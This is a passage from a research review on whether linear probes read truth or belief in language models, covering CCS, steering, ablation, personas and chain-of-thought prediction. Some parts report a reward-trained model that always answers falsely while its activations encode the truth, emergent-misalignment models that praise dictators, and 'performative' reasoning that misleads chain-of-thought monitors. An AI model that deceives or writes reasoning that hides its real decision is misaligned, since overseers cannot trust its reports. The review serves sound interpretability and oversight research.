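As a practical test, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. The probe is therefore useful as a filter, but it lets through many wrong answers. All these tests used a single model, so they can't show whether transfer to questions also improves with capability.

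*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often failed on another, and suggests that models represent truthfulness differently in different domains. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested statements reworded to look less like ordinary training text while keeping their meaning. It concludes that the separation between true and false statements relies on superficial resemblance to that text.

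Ying and colleagues argue that a common truth direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer between kinds of statement. A probe trained on one kind may mix a general direction with features specific to that kind. Their probes trained on just one kind, such as facts, logic or fiction, had AUCs of only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user. But one linear probe trained on all the kinds together, including those lies, did well on every kind. The narrower training had not favored the general direction over the specific features.

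But the more kinds of examples a probe needs to see, the less you can infer from its success on them about how it will do on the next kind. A probe trained on all of them could also be adding up several narrow features, each of which helps with some of the examples.

### Why consistency isn't enough

CCS avoids labels by looking for a probe whose outputs are consistent across a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple facts and their negations. The probes had a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe was detecting "not". Burns and colleagues' normalization should have prevented this by subtracting each group's average activation. It may have failed partly because the probes in this test had a hidden layer, which let them use differences other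 than the averages.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much more general. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Now imagine a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every even question, and the reverse for every odd one. For an even question, the loss is

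[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

For an odd question it is

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

A probe that sorts the questions by length can therefore reach the lowest possible loss. A second theorem shows that for any probe with outputs between 0 and 1, including one that detects truth, you can build another that has the same loss but sorts the questions however you like.

The theorems show that the CCS loss gives no reason to prefer truth over other features. They don't show that training will find a probe for another feature, or that a linear probe could express it. For example, perhaps no direction in the activations tracks whether a question has an even number of words. If CCS finds truth, it is because truth happens to stand out in the activations, and another feature might stand out more.

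### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using prompts that asked whether a movie review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They then trained CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, from 50 random starting points.

On ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. When the extra words were added to the prompts, the probes' accuracy fell to about 50%, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts with "banana" from those with "shed". Two simpler methods that don't use labels did the same. Logistic regression trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained information about the reviews.

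Real data rarely contains anything so contrived, so the next experiment added a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when Alice repeated the opinion emphatically.

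Each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether this last word matched the one in Alice's opinion, rather than a representation of her beliefs.

In a third experiment, there was no word for the probes to match. The task was to pick the topic of a text. Alice dislikes capitalism, so her worked examples gave the wrong topic when the text was about a company and the correct topic otherwise. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. The simpler methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

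### Removing the distraction

It isn't obvious why a planted word should fool CCS. Both versions of a question end in "Banana", so the word by itself can't tell them apart. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it can. Models sometimes represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations:

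| Planted word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

This number flips between the two versions of every question, as truth does. Its average over each column is zero, so the usual normalization doesn't remove it. A probe that reads it will be perfectly consistent, but it will sort the questions by planted word.

Cluster normalization removes such features by subtracting averages within groups. To form the groups, it averages the two activations for each question and clusters the results. These per-question averages contain only what the two versions share, so the groups can reflect the planted word but not which version is true. In the Banana group, the column averages are +1 and −1, and subtracting them leaves zero. Information about the reviews remains because each group contains both good and bad ones.

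On Mistral-7B, the method recovered a good deal of the lost accuracy:

| What the prompt contained | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted random word | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues also found a milder problem than Farquhar and colleagues did. In Mistral, few CCS probes learned Alice's opinion, although most still failed to classify the reviews. They couldn't replicate the company experiment on any of the three models they tried. So how often CCS picks up a distracting feature seems to depend on the model, even though the theorems apply to all of them.

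The method can remove only distractions that form groups unrelated to truth. If Alice were always right, clustering could not separate her opinion from the truth.

Cluster normalization also didn't make the results independent of the prompt. On a set of tricky claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith who doesn't fall for myths. Normalization changed these figures by at most one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can't separate the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates, a problem discussed in the next section. But logistic regression, which uses labels, was 81% accurate with either prompt, so the activations contained the information both times. The professor prompt may only have made it easier to find without labels.

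### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if a probe does detect truth, the model must also use this information to count as having a belief. Researchers test for use by changing the activations and checking how the output responds.

Steering adds a direction d to the activation h, with a strength a:

h′ = h + a·d

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. If d has length 1, this is

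h′ = h − (h·d)d

The choice of direction matters for both. In the earlier two-number example, the difference of means pointed along (1, 0), and logistic regression found (1, −1). Ablating (1, 0) sets the first number to zero. The second number is 2, 0 or −2 for true and false statements alike, so it can't distinguish them.

Ablating (1, −1) moves the true statements to (2.5, 2.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and the false ones to (1.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). The true ones still average higher, so removing the direction that best *detects* truth has not removed all the information about it.

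Each possible result has an innocent explanation:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the answers | The direction can affect the output | Whether the model uses it on ordinary text, and whether the push moved some other feature |
| Steering has no effect | This push doesn't reach the output | Stronger pushes, other layers and nearby directions |
| Ablation changes the answers | The model relied on something along this direction | Whether that something was truth |
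| Ablation has no effect | The model can manage without this direction | Whether it has the same information elsewhere |

Ying and colleagues found that the last problem occurs in practice. They repeatedly trained a probe on every kind of statement in their data, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another. The first five directions were all at right angles to one another, and each separated true statements from false ones well across these kinds. A model that lost one of these directions could therefore still have the others.

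### What happens when you push

Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments on Spanish translations provided some of the best early evidence that truth directions affect a model's answers. Adding a direction for likely text to false statements also worked surprisingly well, but the two kinds of direction differ more when subtracted from *true* statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, subtracting the difference-of-means truth directions had effects between 0.89 and 1.03, where 1 means the model rejects true statements as confidently as it does false ones. Subtracting the likely-text direction had an effect of only 0.27. So likelihood alone can't explain the truth directions' effect, at least in the larger model.

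However, a probe's accuracy predicted its effect poorly. Including "smaller than" statements in a training set of "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the same change reduced the effect of adding the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a direction fitted on 200 questions to separate correct from incorrect answers. On 617 other questions, accuracy differed by 9.1 points between the strongest pushes either way along this direction. The difference was less than a point for a random direction and for one at right angles to the learned direction. The result held in five more models, where the learned direction's advantage was at least 4 points.

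This shows that pushing the model in just any direction doesn't produce the effect. The direction for likely text would be a much stricter control than a random direction, which will barely overlap with any particular feature in a space with thousands of dimensions.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one model trained with rewards answered falsely in every trial involving a "rival", even though a linear probe could read the truth perfectly from its activations. Steering the model by adding the probe's direction didn't produce a single true answer in 1,000 trials at any of four strengths. The paper calls this "decodability, not causal use".

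The result is narrower than that phrase suggests. The strongest of these pushes was 8.6% of the typical size of an activation, while those in *The Confidence Manifold* went up to 25%. A model that never answers truthfully may also be so far from doing so that a push in the right direction has no visible effect. The experiment shows that small pushes don't undo the training, but not that the model ignores the truth when it chooses a false answer. A model that gets every answer wrong must be getting information about the right answers from somewhere.

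### The best probe and the best push

If a model does use a truth direction, you might expect the most accurate probe to be the best place to push. The two-number example gives a reason for doubt, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested it across a whole range of directions in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Sadeghi and Becker, who ran the study, used the formula

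w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ again describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. Larger values of λ reduce the effect of that variation on w. When λ is very large, w points along the difference of means. As λ shrinks, w tilts away from directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. In the two-number example, a huge λ gives (1, 0) and a tiny one gives (1, −1). Setting λ to the average variance within a class gives (2, −1), which lies between them.

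A fair comparison also requires steering with equal strength in each direction. For each direction, the researchers measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, and they compared directions at strengths that changed those predictions equally.

Probes worked best with λ near the average variance, for both truthfulness and review sentiment and in all three models. Their AUCs were 0.96–0.98 at that setting, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers, the best λ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

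Steering with the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the gap between them depends on the concept.

This makes failed steering along a probe's direction weaker evidence against the probe. The probe may be reading information that the model uses, but with weights that work well for reading and poorly for steering. This objection applies to *The Truth Was Never Gone* if its fitted direction is of that kind. Similarly, successful steering along the difference of means doesn't validate a more accurate probe fitted to the same data, since that probe reads a different direction. The truthfulness directions also came from TruthfulQA, the same benchmark as the test questions, so some of what they capture may be specific to it.

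Ying and colleagues found another mismatch when they steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much more likely the model was to give the correct answer than a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions specific to one kind of statement mostly helped, but steering with the general truth direction slightly hurt, even though that direction worked as a probe on every kind. They suggest this may be because the general direction blends the specific ones with features related to pleasing the user, which don't help with facts.

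All of these effects were small. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The gains came mostly from questions on which the model already strongly favored the correct answer. Steering had almost no effect on questions where the model favored the wrong answer, though it should have helped most there if the model knew the correct answer and a truth direction could make it give that answer.

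## Whose belief does a probe read when a model plays a role?

A model asked to answer as Charles Darwin would have in 1882 may write that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. This claim was widely accepted by scientists of Darwin's day but is false, and the same model will deny it when it isn't playing Darwin. If a probe gives the claim a higher truth score during the role-play than before, the score could reflect what Darwin believed or what the model itself treats as true. It could also reflect something else, such as how well the claim fits the preceding text.

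Steering can't easily settle whose belief the probe reads, because a model playing Darwin has to use Darwin's views to write his answers. Comparing how several statements score with and without the role helps more. If the probe detects the character's views, the aether claim should score like an ordinary truth once the role-play begins. If it detects the model's own view, the score should stay low. If it detects how plausible a claim sounds, the aether claim may score above an implausible falsehood even without the role.

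### Falsehoods that Darwin would accept

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) made this comparison for 15 characters. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" but rejected a claim such as Napoleon winning at Waterloo. Both are false, so a probe that detects only truth should treat them alike.

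The researchers got Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B to play the characters in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, describing the character's era, style and limits of knowledge,
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, written in the first person without giving a name,
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character, and
- a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

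Llama identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time after fine-tuning, and only half the time with the biographical examples. A weak effect on the probe with those examples might therefore just mean that the model hadn't taken on the role.

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. These models were trained on bad medical advice, and the test statements included denials of the Holocaust and praise for dictators.

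Sturgeon and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. They placed each test statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last token. Because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, they trained a new probe for each model whose weights had changed. They then rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

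After persona fine-tuning on Llama, the probe's score for falsehoods that the characters would accept rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that people of the era also accepted scored 0.86. The falsehoods had therefore scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, so obsolete science already scored well above the average false statement. This suggests that the probe is probably detecting plausibility to some extent, a possibility the researchers also raise.

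Under emergent misalignment, the statements denying or praising atrocities rose by 0.28. On Qwen, the corresponding figures were 0.04 and 0.15. The order is the same in both models, but the claims being compared are very different. "Adolf Hitler was a visionary leader" is partly a moral judgment, and training a model to give harmful advice might change its moral judgments more readily than its beliefs about physics.

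### How the shift can be small and the gap large

Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the two kinds of falsehood directly:

gap = change for falsehoods the character accepts − change for falsehoods the character rejects

Each change is the probe's raw score during the role-play minus its raw score without it. For persona fine-tuning, the gap on Llama was 0.93, and it was positive for all 15 characters. That seems hard to reconcile with a rise of 0.05 until you look at the separate changes. These are the averages at layer 30:

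| Kind of statement | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| True, and the character would accept it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, and the character would reject it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, but the character would accept it | −0.91 | −0.07 |

Fine-tuning lowered every score, so no kind of statement moved toward "true". But scores fell by only 0.07 for the falsehoods that the character accepts, compared with 1.67 for those that the character rejects. The gap at this layer is therefore −0.07 − (−1.67) = 1.60. The figure of 0.93 comes from layer 56.

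The units differ too. On the rescaled measure, the average false statement and the average true one are 1 apart. Raw scores aren't scaled this way, so a raw gap of 0.93 doesn't mean the aether claim is 93% of the way from false to true. With retrained probes and rescaled scores at layer 56, the gap for persona fine-tuning was within 0.04 of zero.

When the model played Darwin, scores fell the most for simple facts, but it would be strange if the role made the model doubt them. More likely, a persona prompt changes the activations in many ways, and some of these changes lower the probe's score for nearly everything. This is similar to a threshold offset, and comparing two kinds of falsehood removes the part they share. The results from layer 56 also deserve more trust than those from layer 30. When the researchers put ordinary true and false statements into Llama's chat format, a probe trained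 on plain text ranked them no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, but had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56.

The gap is also a poor measure of how fully a model has adopted a character's views. At layer 56, the system prompt alone produced a gap of 0.86. The fine-tuned models had the same kind of prompt during the test, so fine-tuning may have added only 0.07 to the gap. Open Character Training produced a gap of 0.56, less than the prompt alone, although its models were far more willing to defend the characters' false claims.

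Only part of the gap is specific to the character. On Llama at layer 30, the gap was 0.88 when the prompt contained 32 facts from the right person's life, 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives, and about 0.35 with general facts about things like Antarctica. So about three-quarters of the gap appeared without the right biography. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive average, but the results for individual characters ranged from −1.55 to 4.03.

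### Keeping other people's beliefs separate

A model can represent Darwin's views without adopting them, just as it can represent Tom's mistaken belief that Sydney is Australia's capital. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), whom Sturgeon and colleagues cite, found in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* that language models linearly represent both their own beliefs and other people's. One probe could therefore read Tom's belief that the capital is Sydney while another reads the model's own belief that it is Canberra.

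Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a similar separation in their own data. They trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would accept from those the character would reject, and it was 95% accurate. The probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This is consistent with the model representing "people believed this then" separately from "this is true".

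The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Old scientific theories and invented errors probably differ in wording, which could help the probe tell them apart. And a right angle between two directions doesn't prove that they track different properties, since the five truth directions that Ying and colleagues found were also at right angles to one another.

There is also behavioral evidence from *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, in which researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes some claim even though the claim is false. The trained model acted as though it believed the claim only when its system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user.

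The same model can treat a claim as false and also as something that "Qwen3" believes, and the name in the prompt affects which of the two guides its behavior. When the information was put in the prompt rather than trained in, the model instead acted as though Qwen3 believed the claim, but not as though the claim were true.

This makes "the model's own view" harder to identify, since the assistant that normally answers questions may itself be one of the characters the model can play. A later section discusses which of them, if any, holds a belief. When interpreting a probe, this means the model may be playing a persona even if no prompt assigned one.

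### Does the model stand by the character's claims?

A model that had really adopted Darwin's physics should defend it and draw conclusions from it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) developed such tests for facts that researchers implant by training. According to Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of the results, fine-tuning can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, but beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain brittle.

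Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two of the tests. In one, they wrote the false claim into the model's side of the conversation and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second language model judged whether the first stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. For the aether, the question might be whether the Earth's motion through it should affect measurements of the speed of light.

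Here are the results for Llama:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The 0.12 for Open Character Training matches a figure the paper elsewhere describes as the gap between the two kinds of falsehood at layer 30. For emergent misalignment, the probe figure covers only statements about atrocities, while the other two columns appear to cover all 13 categories tested, including harmless ones. Still, persona fine-tuning stands out for how little it changed, even though its models stayed in character almost all the time.

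Across the 15 characters, the fine-tuned models defended truths from the era 65% of the time when challenged, falsehoods that the characters accepted 14% of the time, and falsehoods that the characters rejected only 0.5% of the time. Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, which could explain why he backs down when he hears that many experts disagree, but modesty would apply to true claims as well. Both the character's views and modern knowledge seem to affect the answers. The models often withdrew the claim while continuing to speak as the character.

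The training data may also explain why the fine-tuned models gave up these claims so quickly. All 15 characters answered the same 300 questions, such as "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" A model learns to sound like Darwin from such answers, but it gets little training in the physics of light. When a fact is implanted, by contrast, the model is trained directly on that fact.

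Open Character Training went further, making Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Retrained probes also gave lower scores to truths that the era rejected, but the original probe did not. The training had rotated the truth direction considerably, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in scores comes from a change in the model's view and how much from the change of probe.

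The probe's scores did carry some information about individual claims. Persona models defended claims scoring one standard deviation below the average about 7% of the time, and claims scoring one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time. The correlation was only 0.21, so the score couldn't reliably predict whether a model would defend a particular claim.

### A conversation can reverse the reading

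Persona fine-tuning barely changed the probe's readings. However, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few exchanges reversed another probe's readings.

They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions. After each question, they supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's answer and read the activation at that word. They subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. If "No" is right and scores 2, while "Yes" scores −1, the difference is 3. A negative difference means that the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

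In a preliminary test, researchers told the model that it was opposite day and it should reverse all its answers. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, and the output of a probe trained without this prompt also reversed. The probe may have detected which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one.

So Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts, which tell the model to answer backwards, to the training set and kept labeling the answers by the facts. This forced the new probe to rely on something that stays the same under those prompts. They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They included the chakra conversation because the right answers are less open to argument.

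For general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the new probe still mostly preferred the right answers after both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, its preference reversed. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either one |
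| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The top row shows that the probe hadn't simply stopped working in long conversations. It doesn't show that the model's knowledge survived and only its opinions about chakras changed, because the character and the model agree about general facts. A mystic who thinks she is a god can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so a probe that detects the character's view would also hold steady on those facts.

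Another experiment points more clearly to role-play. Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's reading swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. This looks more like role-play than a lasting change of mind, and the researchers interpret it that way too.

Stories had much less effect. The readings barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one tested. Mentioning a false idea in the prompt is therefore not enough to move the readings much. It seems to matter whether the earlier text presents the idea as the model's own position.

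The researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its behavior and the model criticizes its earlier answers. The readings moved back toward the facts but didn't fully recover. The effect also varied with model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

CCS probes, which are trained without labels, had the same problem. Of 100 such probes, Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 that worked well on general facts without a conversation. These usually did worse than chance on the topic of a long conversation, and often on general facts too.

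### Removing the truth direction barely changes the answers

If a persona changes both the probe's truth score and the model's answer, the change in what the probe reads might be causing the change in the answer. Ghosh (2026) tested this by ablation in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*.

Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Without the persona, they accepted 3–6% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time. With it, they accepted 41–89%, and the probe readings also moved toward "true". Removing the truth directions eliminated only 0–13% of the increase in acceptance.

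Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model produces its answer, which addresses the possibility that the earlier probe was in the wrong place. The new probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used fine-tuning.

Such a high correlation with so little influence suggests a common cause. The persona may change some other feature of the activations, which affects both the answer and the probe's reading. Ghosh thinks such a feature exists at the answer position, but is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect.

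As with any ablation, the model may still have had the same information along other directions. Ghosh's experiment is therefore good evidence that these linear directions aren't necessary for the persona's answers, but weaker evidence that the model ignores truth when it plays the scholar.

Pushing along a direction can also have the opposite of its intended effect in a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations just before the answer, and pushing along it in an empty context made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". After the conversation about consciousness, the push worked roughly as expected, so a method that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

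### Do the three results conflict?

The studies seem to show that a role hardly changes a truth probe's readings, that it reverses them, and that it moves them without affecting the answer. They measured different things, however:

| | Historical characters | Long conversations | Scholar from 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets up the role | A prompt, examples or training | The model's supposed earlier replies | A persona prompt or training |
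| Where the probe reads | End of a statement in the user's message | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | Positions including that of the answer |
| Change in the reading | Small, favoring the character's beliefs | Reversal on the conversation's topic | Toward the character's beliefs |

Ghosh's results may largely agree with those of Sturgeon and colleagues. A probe's reading can follow a persona closely, with the right statements moving in the right direction, while covering only a small part of the distance from false to true. One difference remains, which is that Sturgeon and colleagues' raw scores for accepted falsehoods fell under a system prompt, though they rose relative to the scores for other falsehoods. If the shift Ghosh describes is also relative, the two results are consistent.

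The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found is harder to explain away. Their probe read the answer itself, where the activation can reflect whether "Yes" is what this speaker would reply, whereas at the end of a statement in the user's message, the model hasn't replied yet. But when Sturgeon and colleagues moved their statements into the model's side of the conversation, the results didn't change significantly, so whose turn the probe reads can't fully explain the reversal.

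Differences in probe training don't obviously explain it either. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe to withstand one kind of pressure to answer falsely, while Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements with no persona, so you might expect the first probe's readings to be more stable. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that probes for those traits vary in how well they work. So a truth probe trained without a persona might misread a model that has one.

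Such a probe might read neither party's view. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the user expects false claims, so a *true* statement violates the expectation and counts as a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUC of 0 or 1 here, depending on which class you call positive. Their probes had AUCs near 0.55 on this kind of lying, so they tracked neither truth nor the user's expectations.

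The most important difference is probably what the prompts contain. A prompt to play Darwin gives his era and manner, and leaves the model to work out what he thought about light. In the chakras conversation, the model repeatedly endorses claims about chakras and is then asked about those same claims. This would explain why the probe's reading holds for general facts, why stories have little effect on it, and why arguing the other side swings it back.

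You could test this explanation by having Darwin argue for the aether over several turns, then using the probe to score the same claim in a new user message and in the model's reply. If both scores reversed, how strongly the character had already committed to the claim would explain most of the disagreement between the studies. If only the score in the reply reversed, the probe there would be tracking what the character is about to defend, while the model still represented the aether as false.

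## What does probing add when a model reasons aloud?

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering (its chain of thought), researchers usually train probes to predict the answer the model will give, not whether a statement is true. If the model is going to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the correct output for this kind of probe is "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra.

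These probes can show that a model has an answer it hasn't written yet, but not that the answer is correct. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained such a probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model answered incorrectly, the probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the right answer less than 12% of the time.

### Three ways to predict the answer early

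Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early they could predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions with four options. Those in MMLU-Redux cover 57 subjects and mainly require recall, while those in GPQA-Diamond are graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At points throughout the reasoning, the researchers predicted the final letter in three ways:

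- an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation,
- forced answering, which cuts the reasoning short, inserts the beginning of an answer, and compares the model's scores for the four letters, and
- a monitor, which is a second language model that reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it points to, or "N/A" if it points to none.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and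 improved gradually.

They summarize the contrast with these figures:

| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answering vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The figures are differences in how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rises, not in accuracy itself. Suppose the probe goes from 85% to 95% over the course of the reasoning and the monitor from 25% to 95%. The rises are 0.10 and 0.70, so the difference is 0.60. If the probe instead goes from 50% to 80% and the monitor from 30% to 60%, the difference is zero, even though the probe is 20 points ahead throughout. R1's 0.012 on GPQA means the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the figure on the hard questions is about half the figure on the easy ones,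 a much weaker contrast than R1's.

Some of the gap on easy questions comes from the monitor's prompt, which instructed it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The other two methods always name a letter. If the reasoning leans slightly toward B, the monitor may detect this but still answer "N/A", which earns no credit.

### Asking works too, if you interrupt

On the two large models, forced answering predicted the final answer about as well as the probe. When the two methods disagreed early in R1's reasoning on MMLU, forced answering was right more often. On GPT-OSS, the probe did better on MMLU and forced answering did better on GPQA.

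Forced answering is a form of prompting. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations or any labeled examples, while the probe had to learn from other MMLU questions. So R1's early answer isn't hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, because anyone who can interrupt the model and see its output probabilities can find it. Both methods can find the answer before the written reasoning states it. A model may have an answer that it hasn't written down yet, and the text it writes in the meantime isn't a reply to the question "What would you answer now?"

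The probe had a clearer advantage on smaller models that learned to reason from R1's output. With the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions, it was more accurate than forced answering. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suspect that small models perform badly when their reasoning is ended abruptly. If so, part of the probe's advantage comes from forced answering being a poor way to question these models.

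Probes also take less compute than forced answering, which needs an extra run of the model at every point you want to test. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so you can use one to stop the reasoning early. For R1 on MMLU, stopping once the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The paper's abstract instead gives reductions of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, without stating the thresholds.

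These results depended on using an attention probe. Averaged over all positions in R1's reasoning on MMLU, the attention probe was 88% accurate, while a linear probe reading one token at a time was only 32% accurate. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, about chance. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model's answer isn't readable at every token. Someone who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that R1 had no answer until near the end of its reasoning.

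### When does a model commit to an answer?

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on math, logic and science problems, excluding problems that a model could solve without reasoning. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b on one set of math problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

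Scalena and colleagues call this jump the commitment boundary. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The model family affected its position more than the difficulty of the task did, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty. But the two studies select different questions. Scalena and colleagues would probably have excluded many of the easy questions that make R1's reasoning look performative.

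To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. This comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. When they changed the later text, the model could still read the original earlier part, but when they changed the earlier part, they also removed the later text, which might have corrected the errors.

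Other experiments disagree about how early the answer appears:

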